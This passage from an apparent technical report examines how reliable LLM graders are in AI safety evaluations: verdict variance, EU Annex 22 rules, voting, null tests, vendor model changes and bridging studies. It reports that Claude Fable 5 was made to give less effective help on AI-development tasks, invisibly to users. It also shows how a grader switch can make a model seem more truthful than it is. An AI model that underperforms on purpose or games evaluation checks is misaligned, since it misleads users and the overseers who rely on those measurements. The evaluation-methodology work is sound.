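| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The disagreements came mostly from a minority of items. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5 percent, any two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. The true disagreement rates may be somewhat higher, because the server may have returned stored answers to some of the repeated requests. All four judges ran on one company's cloud, and stronger models have since replaced them.

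*Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study published in August, is closer to safety work because it tested nine models on tasks such as classifying unsafe or toxic text. Between 2 and 9 percent of verdicts changed under manipulations that should make no difference: repetition, a random 64-character string added to the instructions, and a swap in the order of two opposing arguments. The figures average all three, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so ordinary transcripts would probably produce fewer changes.

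Judges' verdicts vary more at higher sampling temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70 percent at temperature one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small, older OpenAI models on 29 pairs of similarly good answers and found an average flip rate of 13.6 percent at temperature one. At temperature zero, the rate was 2.8 percent for one model and 7.9 percent for the other. The order of the answers varied between trials, so some of these flips may reflect order instead of chance.

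Yagubyan and Ayyagari also define "flip rate" differently. Yagubyan's is the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict, while Ayyagari's is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If 20 percent of runs differ from the majority, about 32 percent of pairs disagree, so the same judge can look much less stable under Ayyagari's definition.

This kind of variation has little effect on a reported rate. Suppose 400 of the completion grader's 10,000 transcripts are equally likely to be flagged or not, and the rest always get the same label. The number of flags would have a standard deviation of only about ten, out of roughly 670. Similarly, in Ayyagari's experiment, no model went from beating the reference answers overall to losing to them on any rerun. Close rankings were less stable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least half of all pairs of reruns.

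For a triage scanner, a single transcript may be the only record of a serious incident. If the scanner flags that transcript in 60 percent of runs, one run has a 40 percent chance of missing it. Running the scanner three independent times, and having people read anything flagged even once, reduces that chance to 6.4 percent. False alarms also accumulate over the extra runs, as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts.

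### The European rule and its reconsideration

Section 1 of the draft Annex 22 covers models that, "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs". PIC/S says models that might not do so should not be used in critical applications. The draft also rules out models that keep learning during use. It excludes generative AI and language models by name, although a language model with fixed weights and batch-invariant kernels would seem to meet both conditions.

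The consultation ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025, and drew about 1,300 comments. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to allow language models in critical uses if a robust risk framework supported them. The regulators replied that they had no position yet, according to the summary notes from EMA (2026). The agency has since said that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing the technology.

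EMA then held a two-day workshop, with an open session for experts on June 30 and a closed one for the drafting group on July 1. It asked the experts how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models, and how reliably guardrails (automatic checks on a model's inputs and outputs) catch invented data. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists people from industry or professional associations as leads for all six topics, including an ISPE speaker on validation. The associations' members would benefit from a looser rule, though EMA also invited academics and other regulators.

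In February the agency expected to publish a final text by the end of the year. In November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft, so the exclusion may change.

One proposal for replacing a ban with controls appeared in ISPE's magazine, as an article by two authors and not as ISPE policy. Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, suggest choosing from seven layers according to risk:

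1. Input guardrails check that the input belongs to the intended use.
2. Domain knowledge comes from verified documents that the system retrieves and gives to the model.
3. Model selection includes a record of the supplier's and the model's limitations.
4. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of correct answers.
5. Output guardrails check format, key facts and confidence, or compare several runs.
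6. Monitoring includes giving a sample of the same tasks to people and tracking how often they agree with the system.
7. Explainability and transparency include a log of every step for later review.

An evaluator could use most of these layers. For example, the completion grader's intended-use statement prohibits transcripts with missing tool results, and an input guardrail could reject them. But the article doesn't measure how many errors the layers would catch, separately or together. It also warns that a second language model used as a check can have the same weaknesses as the first.

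They also suggest that a system could store its outputs and return the same one when an input repeats. This would satisfy the "identical inputs" condition but wouldn't make the grader more accurate, since it would repeat wrong verdicts too. A transcript with one extra space would also count as a new input, so its verdict could still differ.

### For and against requiring identical outputs

The best argument for determinism is that it makes tests repeatable. If a deterministic grader misses a false claim, an engineer can change one line of the prompt, run the transcript again and know that any new verdict came from the edit. With a grader that varies, the engineer needs many runs to tell an improvement from luck. Determinism also prevents evaluators from getting a pass by rerunning an unchanged test. A grader with a 20 percent chance of passing each time has a 67 percent chance of passing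 at least once in five attempts.

A deterministic grader gives identical inputs the same verdict, but that verdict can be consistently wrong. Identical inputs also rarely occur outside a test, so it matters more whether nearly identical inputs get the same verdict. A deterministic grader can still change its verdict when one irrelevant word changes. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), one measure of a Qwen judge's inconsistency was 0.405 at temperature 0.1 and 0.415 at temperature 0.9, so sampling evidently contributed little to the inconsistency.

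The industry also accepts variation elsewhere. Drapeau cites biological assays, and Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* makes a similar argument using visual inspection.

Repeated measurements in a good assay scatter around the true value, so their average is close to it, but a grader's runs may scatter around the wrong label. A defender of the exclusion could therefore object that these comparisons make language models look better than they are. This is a good reason not to rely on averages, but it doesn't support the exclusion, because making a grader deterministic wouldn't correct the label. For graders, measured error rates and tests with small changes to the input seem more useful than a rule about identical inputs.

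### Runs, wordings and graders

A verdict can vary between runs, between wordings of the prompt and between grader models. Repeating the same prompt on the same grader reduces only the first kind. If the three are independent, the variance of a result averaged over R runs is

variance between graders + variance between wordings + (variance between runs) / R

Suppose a reported violation rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between runs, 1 point between wordings and 2 points between graders. With one grader and one wording, the overall standard deviation is 2.3 points for a single run and 2.2 points for the average of 100 runs. Averaging four runs, each with a different grader and wording, would reduce it to 1.1 points if their errors were unrelated, which is often doubtful.

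The measurements suggest that the last two kinds are often larger than the first. When Yagubyan compared two prompts that were meant to be equivalent, the majority verdict over 20 runs changed in five of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts over 50 runs agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs.

Ayyagari listed 15 expected rankings, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every rerun with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held across all reruns of all judges. On a benchmark scored from 1 to 10, the average score ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 depending on the judge.

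The choice of test items also adds uncertainty. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate statistically. A deterministic judge would also have left six pairs unresolved, because the main limit was the number of prompts.

NIST, the US standards agency, has published a method for this kind of analysis, AI 800-3, which its *New Report* summarized in February 2026. The method splits the variance in models' results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In one example, a group of models averaged about 83 percent on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, their results on the table questions were more consistent on any given question but varied more from one question to the next.

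NIST applies the method to models under test, but it would be just as useful for graders. A grader that is right 83 percent of the time might always be right on 83 percent of transcripts and always wrong on the rest, in which case repeated runs would not make it more accurate. But if it has an 83 percent chance of being right on every transcript, the majority verdict of five independent runs would be right 96 percent of the time.

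The share of variance due to noise needs careful interpretation because it depends on the test items. In Yagubyan's study, 45 percent of the variance in scores was noise on the same question, but nearly all the answers were good, so there was little real difference to detect. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. If the answers' true quality had a standard deviation of two points, the same noise would be only 8 percent of the variance.

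### What majority voting can fix

Suppose a grader has probability p of being right on a given transcript, and the evaluator takes the majority of five independent runs. The majority is right if at least three runs are, which has probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

For p = 0.8 this is 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205, or 94 percent. For p = 0.3 it is only 16 percent, so voting has made the grader worse. Here is the effect on a test set where p is 0.8 for four fifths of the transcripts and 0.3 for the rest:

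| Runs | Right when p = 0.8 | Right when p = 0.3 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 79% |
| 11 | 99% | 8% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The overall figure improves quickly and then levels off. If the transcripts with p = 0.3 are the subtle violations, a majority vote over 11 runs misses nearly all of them, whereas a single run would catch 30 percent.

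Yagubyan found that it took an average of 11 runs for a judge's majority verdict to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs. On the less stable items, even 50 runs were not enough. These figures measure how many runs it takes to find a judge's most common verdict, which may be wrong.

The runs used for a vote must also be independent. At temperature zero they may differ only by rounding errors, so an evaluator should set the temperature above zero. The evaluator should also check that the server generates a new reply for each run instead of returning a stored one.

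### Null tests

A null test gives an instrument an input with no signal in it. For example, a laboratory runs a blank sample to see whether its equipment detects a substance that isn't there. A judge that compares answers can be tested with two copies of the same answer, which should always produce a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls any preference between identical answers "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in the dark.

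In Usami and colleagues' main study, two Qwen models each compared 102 pairs of identical items under a neutral prompt and a stricter one, and called every pair a tie. Zero out of 102 still leaves an upper bound of 2.9 percent on the true rate of preferring one copy. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the same pairs under the neutral prompt and preferred one copy in two cases. Its upper bound was 6.0 percent, above the 5 percent limit the researchers had set in advance, so they did not certify it. They point out that this doesn't show that its true rate is above 5 percent.

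An earlier test shows why null results need to be separated by type of input. Llama-3.1-8B called all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers a tie, but picked a winner in all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs that contained only spaces. Its pooled rate of false preferences was 67 percent, although every error was on a blank answer. These errors could still matter in a safety evaluation, where blank outputs are fairly common when a filter blocks a reply.

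A judge that always answers "tie" would pass every null test, so Usami and colleagues also measured how often judges chose the better of two different answers. In a larger test with 485 tasks, one model showed no false preferences and met the overall standard for choosing the better answer. But on questions about following precise instructions, it chose the benchmark's preferred answer only 38 percent of the time under the stricter prompt.

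The completion grader grades single transcripts, so it needs a different null test. The evaluator could submit the same transcripts twice, attributed once to the new model and once to the current model, and compare the rates. If the rates are 6.7 and 6.9 percent, a difference of 0.2 points between two real models is not enough to claim an improvement.

### Confidence and "undecided"

Section 9 of the draft Annex 22 offers another way to deal with unstable verdicts. PIC/S wants the system to log a confidence score for each test verdict where applicable, and to use a confidence threshold so that the model gives verdicts only when suitable. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided".

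Language models don't come with a trustworthy confidence score. *Jagged Judges* reviews three common substitutes. The evaluator can ask the model how confident it is, but the answer tends to be overconfident. The evaluator can count how often repeated runs agree, but this requires more runs and also tends to overstate confidence. Or the evaluator can check the probability of the verdict token, but many vendors no longer reveal it. That probability is also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering, because the reasoning may already have determined the verdict.

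A rule based on repeated runs shows the problem. Suppose the evaluator accepts a verdict if at least four of five runs agree and otherwise records "undecided":

| Chance that one run is right | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74% | 1% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

The rule works well on the first kind of transcript, but on the second it accepts a wrong verdict more than half the time, and nobody will look at that verdict again.

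Agreement among different models may be a better signal. In the Meta study, the size of the majority in a panel of models was the best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure from further arguments. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, and different graders often make the same errors.

A grader's confidence scores need testing against human labels. The evaluator can group labeled transcripts by confidence score and check how often the grader was right in each group. If 300 transcripts have a score of 95 percent and the grader was right on 255 of them (85 percent), the scores are too high. They may still be useful for choosing which transcripts people should read, as long as accuracy falls when confidence does. If the grader is right 85 percent of the time at every level of confidence, choosing transcripts below a threshold will find its errors no more often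 than choosing at random.

Even a sensible threshold eliminates some correct verdicts. Usami and colleagues' stricter prompt made one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, call ties more often. In 204 comparisons with a known better answer, ties rose from one to 67. Wrong choices fell by 19, from 35 to 16, but correct ones fell by 48, from 168 to 120. With the newer Qwen3.6-35B, the stricter prompt produced more ties and more wrong choices.

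Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who handles the undecided cases. If a grader's verdicts varied on 12.5 percent of 10,000 transcripts, as Gemini's did on its comparisons, people would have to read 1,250 transcripts. At an hour each, that is about seven months of full-time work for one person. An evaluator without the staff for this could read a random sample of the undecided transcripts to estimate how many contain violations, but would not find every serious incident among them.

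## Model updates, change control and revalidation

Run-to-run noise stays about the same size, so an evaluator who measures it in March can allow for it in April. A change to the grader can shift many verdicts in the same direction, and averaging over runs won't remove the shift. If the completion grader flags 6.7 percent of the current model's transcripts in March and 3.8 percent of the new model's in April, the new model may be more honest, or the grader may have changed.

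### Change control and configuration control

The last section of PIC/S's draft Annex 22 covers the period after release. Clause 10.1 requires the tested model, the system around it and the whole process to be under change control before operational use. Change control also covers physical objects that the model takes as input, and staff must fully justify any decision not to retest after a change. *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, a guide by the consultancy QbD Group, therefore treats retesting as the default.

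Configuration control, in clause 10.2, deals with changes that nobody proposed. The company records the setup it tested and uses "effective measures" to detect any unauthorized change. On the tablet line, a technician who asks permission to fit a new lamp is following change control. Configuration control includes a nightly comparison of the installed software with the approved version, which would catch a patch that the camera's vendor installed remotely.

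Clauses 10.3 and 10.4 add two kinds of monitoring. The company regularly measures performance with the model's metrics to catch problems such as a fading lamp. It also defines drift metrics and uses them to check whether the inputs are still of the kind it tested. A grader can pass one check and fail the other. If a new model under test writes 90-page transcripts, the completion grader may still do perfectly on its old test items, but the new transcripts exceed the 60-page limit of its intended use.

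ECA Academy's *Change Control for Computerised Systems* quotes the older, more general rule in Annex 11, that staff should change a system or its configuration only "in accordance with a defined procedure". Under Annex 15, responsible people approve each change, and somebody evaluates its impact before the final approval. Periodic reviews then cover the accumulated changes. A six-monthly review of a grader might reveal five prompt edits, each too small to justify a retest, that together changed what counts as a false claim.

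### Who changes what

A grader has more moving parts than a camera, and several of them belong to someone else.

| Part | Example of a change | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | A newer model answers under the old name | Vendor |
| Prompt and rubric | A clearer definition of partial success | Evaluator |
| Settings | Less room for reasoning before the verdict | Evaluator or vendor |
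| Surrounding code | A new rule for cutting long transcripts | Evaluator |
| Safety filters | A stricter check for biology | Vendor |
| Routing | A weaker model answers some requests | Vendor |
| Models under test | A new release with a different writing style | Their developers |

The evaluator's own changes are the most frequent and the easiest to control. If the prompt, rubric, settings and code are kept in one repository, nobody can alter them without leaving a record, and the pipeline can be set to block unapproved versions. Storing them with a vendor is riskier. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored, reusable prompts and its evaluation tool, including the built-in graders. It gave about six months' notice, but anyone who kept an approved grader there had to rebuild it elsewhere, which counts as a change to the grader.

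Vendors also remove settings, and temperature is the main example. Google deprecated it in July 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as removed from the API version dated October 21, where a request that includes it returns an error. An evaluator whose approved configuration specifies temperature zero can't keep that setting in the new version.

### What vendors promise

Some vendors now offer pinned versions, which are model names that always refer to the same weights. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and that any new version gets a new name. Some of its older short names instead point to the latest snapshot of a version. Google has names that end in "latest", which it moved to newer models in January and again in May. Names like these are unsuitable for graders because the model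 behind them can change.

A pinned version lasts only until the vendor retires it.

| Vendor | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for public models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days' notice, retired November 30, 2026 |
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialized variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice, shuts down January 14, 2027 |
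| Google (Gemini API) | Varies | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days' notice, replaced December 1, 2026 |

OpenAI gave half the notice for GPT-4.1 that its policy sets for generally available models. The policy allows exceptions for safety and compliance, but OpenAI has not said whether this is one.

Many of the graders whose error rates researchers have carefully measured are on these lists. RAND's comparison of grading setups relied heavily on GPT-4.1. The refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues validated on 400 transcripts used either GPT-5, which shuts down on December 11, or Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired in June. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to use the same graders and rubrics when comparing results across models or over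 time, but an evaluator who uses a grader through a vendor can do that only while the vendor offers it.

When Anthropic or OpenAI retires a model, requests to it fail, which interrupts grading but can't produce a wrong verdict. Google often redirects the requests to a newer model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September it said it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice", and it gave that notice 45 days later. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1. Ayyagari's experiment on repeated verdicts used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, so anyone who repeated it today through the Gemini API under the same model name would be testing a different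 model.

Some redirected pipelines will break because the newer model no longer accepts certain settings. Those that keep working are more worrying because the change is easier to miss. On December 15, Google will start sending requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which will be nine weeks old by then, to Gemini 4 Carbon. The two models share a request format, so existing software will keep working, and an evaluator who missed the announcement might notice only a larger bill. Customers who reach Gemini through Google Cloud typically get an error when they request a retired model, which is better for evaluators because it alerts them to the change.

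### Changes behind a fixed name

A model's behavior can change even when its weights are pinned. Anthropic says that it can update its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic without changing the weights, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Customers apparently have to notice the differences themselves, and Anthropic tells them that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of unexpected differences under a stable model name.

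Claude Fable 5 is an example of how large such differences can be. When Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, it limited the model's help with some AI-development tasks in a way that was "not visible to the user" (Fortune, 2026). The model still answered, but less effectively than it could have. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. That average would be a poor estimate for an evaluator who grades transcripts of AI research, because nearly all of those transcripts concern the restricted subject.

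Anthropic soon changed this arrangement. In a changelog entry dated June 11, two days after launch, its *System Card* (2026) for the model replaced the description of the hidden safeguard with one that passes such requests to an Opus model, as already happened with cybersecurity and biology requests. Anthropic later suspended the model and brought it back with stricter filters. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a brief news summary, reports that it then scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark than it had in June. A single benchmark is thin evidence, and the drop could come from refusals, the weaker substitute or something else. Whatever the cause, the "Claude Fable 5" that returned was not the same instrument as the one in June.

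The substitute, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in June, has changed too. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, it is now Opus 5 for biology and AI development, and still Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic updated its biology filter on its own platform on August 6, with updates on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds due later. For a while, two evaluators using the same model name on the same day could have had different filters because they were on different platforms.

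This matters more for graders than for most software, because the filters check everything the model reads. A transcript of an agent building an exploit is the kind of text they are designed to catch, even when the model is only asked to label it. Switching is also off by default for customers who connect their own software. Until they configure it, a blocked request comes back marked as successful, with a code giving the reason the model stopped. A pipeline that checks only for errors could record thousands of these replies as completed gradings with no verdict.

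*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes the same problem in tests of Fable 5 itself. The testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that used Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked questions and one that counted blocked questions as wrong. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent with Opus 4.8's answers, which put it in second place, and 56 percent without them, which put it in 94th. The two scores differed by only 0.2 points on Vals AI's overall index, so a reader who saw only that index would not have noticed the problem.

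A grader with a fallback consists of two models and a filter that decides which of them grades each transcript. Suppose the main model catches 90 percent of violations and its substitute catches 75 percent. Even if the filter sends only 8 percent of transcripts to the substitute, those may plausibly contain half of the violations when the filter looks for dangerous material. The pair would then catch 82.5 percent. The acceptance test has to cover the pair and report results for each model separately. The evaluator also needs to repeat the test when the vendor changes the filter or the substitute, but may not find out about the change.

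Drapeau raises the same problem for drug makers and would settle it in the contract before writing a procedure. An evaluator could ask the vendor to give notice of filter changes, name the model that produced each answer, and return an error instead of redirecting a request. A government institute might get all of that, but a three-person nonprofit probably won't, so it has to rely on its own tests.

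### Weights on the evaluator's own machines

An evaluator who downloads a model's weights can avoid most of these problems. A checksum, a short code computed from the file, shows whether the weights have changed. No vendor can retire the copy, and no outside filter can block a biology transcript. Five years later, the evaluator can use the same grader on a new model and an old one. The software that runs the grader, the type of chip and the precision of the arithmetic also need to stay fixed, since changing them can change close verdicts. Renting the same open model from a hosting company gives up much of the advantage, because the host may change any of these.

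Downloadable models are often weaker, but a weaker model isn't always a worse grader, as Llama 4 Maverick's results in the RAND tests suggested. How much a somewhat worse grader matters also depends on its job. If the frozen grader catches 80 percent of false claims instead of 90, with the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, the correction described earlier still recovers the true rate, with an uncertainty about 13 percent larger. That seems acceptable for a measurement that stays comparable from year to year. The lower catch rate isn't worth accepting for triage, because no correction can recover an incident that the scanner never flagged.

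A sensible compromise is to use the strong hosted grader for the main result and run a frozen one on the same transcripts. If the hosted grader's rate falls from 6.7 to 3.8 percent while the frozen grader's rate stays at 9 percent, the evaluator has reason to check first whether the hosted grader has changed. The divergence doesn't prove that it has, because a new model's writing style can affect one grader more than the other.

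A frozen grader can still become outdated because the transcripts it grades change. New models write longer transcripts, use new tools and perhaps make subtler false claims.

### Scheduled checks and control limits

The basic tool for catching unannounced changes is a fixed set of reference items that the grader labels on a schedule. It is better to count changed verdicts than to measure accuracy, because an update that corrects five verdicts and spoils five others leaves accuracy the same. A changed verdict is one that differs from the usual verdict on that item at the time of the grader's acceptance test.

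During acceptance, an evaluator might run the grader ten times on 200 reference items, store the most common verdict for each, and find that a typical run differs from the stored verdicts on four items, or 2 percent. If every item is equally likely to flip, the standard deviation is about two. The control limit, the value that triggers an investigation, is commonly set three standard deviations above the average, which here is ten changed verdicts. An unchanged grader would exceed that limit in about one run out of 400, or once in nearly eight years of weekly checks. If an update raised the share of changed verdicts to 7 percent, a single check would catch it 83 percent of the time.

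In practice, a few borderline items do most of the flipping, which makes the count steadier than this, so evaluators should set the limit from their own repeated runs. A few details decide whether the check works:

- The reference items should go through the same account, cloud platform and code as real transcripts. Otherwise the check could pass on a system that nobody uses.
- Each run should be compared with the verdicts from acceptance, since a comparison with last week's run would never reveal a slow drift.
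- The set needs items on topics that filters are likely to block. Blanks and fallbacks need their own, much tighter limits, because a new filter might affect only 3 percent of transcripts.
- Someone has to track the inputs as well, for example the length of transcripts, the languages in them and the share that the pipeline cuts short.

When a check fails, every result since the last passed check is in doubt. That could be up to a week of grading if checks are weekly, or up to a quarter if they are quarterly. When grading informs a release decision, it makes sense to run the reference items immediately before and after the grading.

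Not every change calls for the same response. This is one reasonable scheme for a high-risk grader:

| Change | Smallest reasonable retest |
|---|---|
| Code that only displays results | Scripted tests of the code |
| Parser, transcript cutoff or retry rule | All reference items, with a person reading every changed verdict |
| Wording of the prompt | Acceptance test on transcripts that played no part in the edit |
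| Definition in the rubric | New human labels and a full acceptance test, then regrading of any old results used for comparison |
| Vendor's filter or fallback model | Reference items on the affected topics |
| New weights | Full acceptance test and a bridging study |
| New model under test | Human labels on a sample of its transcripts |
| Failed check with no known cause | No reporting until someone has explained it |

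### A bridging study on 500 items

A bridging study runs the old and new graders on the same items so that their results can be related. It has to take place while the old grader is still available, so evaluators need enough notice before it is retired. Sixty days is enough for an evaluator who already has labeled transcripts. Two weeks would not be enough to label 500 transcripts from scratch, which would take three people about four weeks at an hour per transcript.

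Before the study, the evaluator sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy it will accept from the new grader. With the margin used here, two percentage points, the new grader passes only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the loss lies below two points. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because with only 20 items the evaluator would almost always find none.

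Both graders then label 500 transcripts with known answers, 100 of them with false claims:

| | False claims | Honest transcripts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders right | 63 | 377 | 440 |
| Only the old grader right | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Only the new grader right | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The old grader is right on 470 transcripts (94 percent) and the new one on 455 (91 percent), a loss of three points. Only the 45 transcripts on which exactly one grader is right affect this difference. With b = 30, c = 15 and n = 500, its standard error is

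√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(45 − 0.45) / 500 = 1.33 percentage points

The 95 percent interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.33, or about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The upper end is well above two, so the new grader fails. Someone who treated the two accuracies as coming from separate samples would have got an interval of about −0.3 to 6.3 and might have concluded that the graders were equally good.

The study is also too small for its margin. Even if the two graders had been right equally often on the transcripts where only one of them was right, the interval would have reached 2.6 points and the new grader would still have failed. With 45 such transcripts, the new grader would have had to be right on at least 25 to pass. If the graders are equally accurate and only one is right on 9 percent of transcripts, the evaluator needs about 2,360 transcripts for a 90 percent chance of a pass, which would take one person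 more than a year to label. A four-point margin would require about 590. Evaluators should do this arithmetic before they choose a margin, because people will ignore the result if the margin is too strict for anyone to test.

The old grader caught 90 of the 100 false claims in the table, and the new one catches 65. Overall accuracy falls by only three points, partly because the new grader also raises fewer false alarms, 10 instead of 20. For a release decision, the missed false claims make the new grader far worse than the three-point loss suggests, so the margin for missed violations should be separate from the margin for accuracy.

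### How an unbridged switch looks like progress

Suppose the evaluator skips the study. The old grader has labeled 10,000 transcripts from the current model, and the new grader labels 10,000 from its successor. Both models make false claims in 2 percent of transcripts.

| | Current model, old grader | New model, new grader |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 180 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Honest transcripts flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 245 of 9,800 |
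| Reported rate | 6.7% | 3.8% |

The reported rate has fallen by 44 percent, although the models behave identically. With 10,000 transcripts on each side and a tiny margin of error, a developer could honestly announce a large improvement in truthfulness. Applying the old grader's correction to the new figure gives a rate below zero. Correcting it with the new grader's sensitivity of 65 percent and specificity of 97.5 percent brings the estimate back to 2 percent.

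The simplest protection is to keep the old transcripts and regrade them. If the new grader also labels the current model's 10,000 transcripts, it will flag about 3.8 percent of them, and the apparent improvement will disappear. Regrading takes computing time but no human labels. It doesn't show which grader is right, and it fails if the new grader treats the two models differently, but it would keep the evaluator from mistaking a change of grader for an improvement in the model. An evaluator who has deleted the transcripts, or never had permission to keep them, can't compare the two models with the same grader once the old grader is gone.

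A replacement grader needs revalidation even when it looks very good. In November, Google released Gemini Decision 1, a model that returns only decisions, such as yes or no or a rubric score, and that Google describes as calibrated. It might well be an excellent grader, but an evaluator would still have to measure how often it notices false claims of completion and how much that rate differs from the old grader's.

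### Plans approved in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI face a similar problem, since they want to improve their models without going back to the regulator each time. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which it described in final guidance in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. It describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes under that protocol without a new submission, as long as the device stays within its intended use.

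This idea is most useful to evaluators because it has them set the margin before they see the results. A team that sets it afterward, two days before the old grader becomes unavailable, will be tempted to choose a margin that the new grader meets. A plan written in January for the completion grader could require any replacement to have pinned weights, come from a developer other than the one whose model is under test, and lose no more than four points of accuracy and five points of sensitivity. It could also name the person who decides.

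Other parts transfer less well. A device maker controls its own changes and can describe them, whereas a vendor's next model may not exist when the evaluator writes the plan. The FDA would probably not accept "We will adopt whatever the vendor recommends" as a description. If an update fails the test, a device maker can keep selling the old version, but an evaluator can't keep using a grader that the vendor has retired. The plan therefore needs a fallback, such as a frozen open-weight grader or people reading a random sample. The evaluator also approves its own plan unless an outside body reviews it.

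### Lessons from blood tests

ICH M10, the international guideline on measuring drugs in blood and other biological samples, is the closest precedent for a bridging study. It requires cross-validation when results from different methods or laboratories will be combined or compared. (This differs from cross-validation in machine learning, which repeatedly splits one data set.) Both methods measure the same control samples at low, medium and high concentrations and, if available, at least 30 real study samples across the range. The laboratory then looks for bias, meaning a consistent difference between the methods, for example by plotting each sample's difference against the average of its two results.

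Many comparisons of graders go wrong at that last step. Two graders can rank transcripts identically even if one always scores them a point higher, and they can agree on 95 percent of transcripts even if one reports half as many violations. M10 sets no pass mark for bias and leaves the laboratory to judge what the difference means for the study. This approach suits graders too, because a bias that hardly matters for finding examples could reverse a comparison between two models. The guideline also strongly discourages using more than one method within a single study that compares how the body absorbs two products. The equivalent rule for an evaluator is to use the same grader throughout a comparison of models, or to regrade everything if the grader changes.

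The figure of 30 does not carry over to yes-or-no grades, because each grade gives much less information than a concentration. With 30 transcripts and graders that disagree on 9 percent of them, the study's result would depend on about three transcripts.

### Keeping up with releases

A skeptic could argue that these procedures suit an industry where a camera lasts ten years, but that language models change too quickly for them. Google released four versions of its Flash model in the 15 weeks between May 19 and September 2, 2026. Running a 400-transcript acceptance test on each version, at an hour per transcript, would take one person working full time 40 weeks.

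Evaluators don't have to adopt every release; they need to replace a grader only when the vendor retires the model or a better one is worth the work of switching. Retirements can be fairly rare. Anthropic's schedule gives its recent models at least a year from release, so a grader built on Claude Opus 5.5 should last until at least September 22, 2027. Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, lasted eight weeks. A long guaranteed life may therefore be worth more in a grader than a few points of accuracy, although evaluators seem to choose mostly on accuracy and price.

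The objection is stronger for the models under test. Each new one needs some new human labels, and developers don't slow down to let evaluators collect them. As these models improve, an old grader may also stop detecting their mistakes, which forces an upgrade even when the vendor doesn't require one. An evaluator who can't keep up can still publish the result with the date of the last test and the models it covered. That falls short of a validated state, but it lets readers see how old the evidence is.

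### Worn-out reference items

Reference items can also become less reliable with use, because every check sends them to the vendor. Anthropic, for example, required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark with a private test set, declined to run its verified tests on the model for that reason. If reference items end up in training data, weekly checks of the old grader are barely affected, because its weights are already fixed. A bridging study can be badly wrong, because the replacement may have seen the answers and would then look better than it is.

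Even if validation items never leak, the evaluator's own staff can spoil them by editing the prompt to fix the model's mistakes on them, which turns the items into tuning data.

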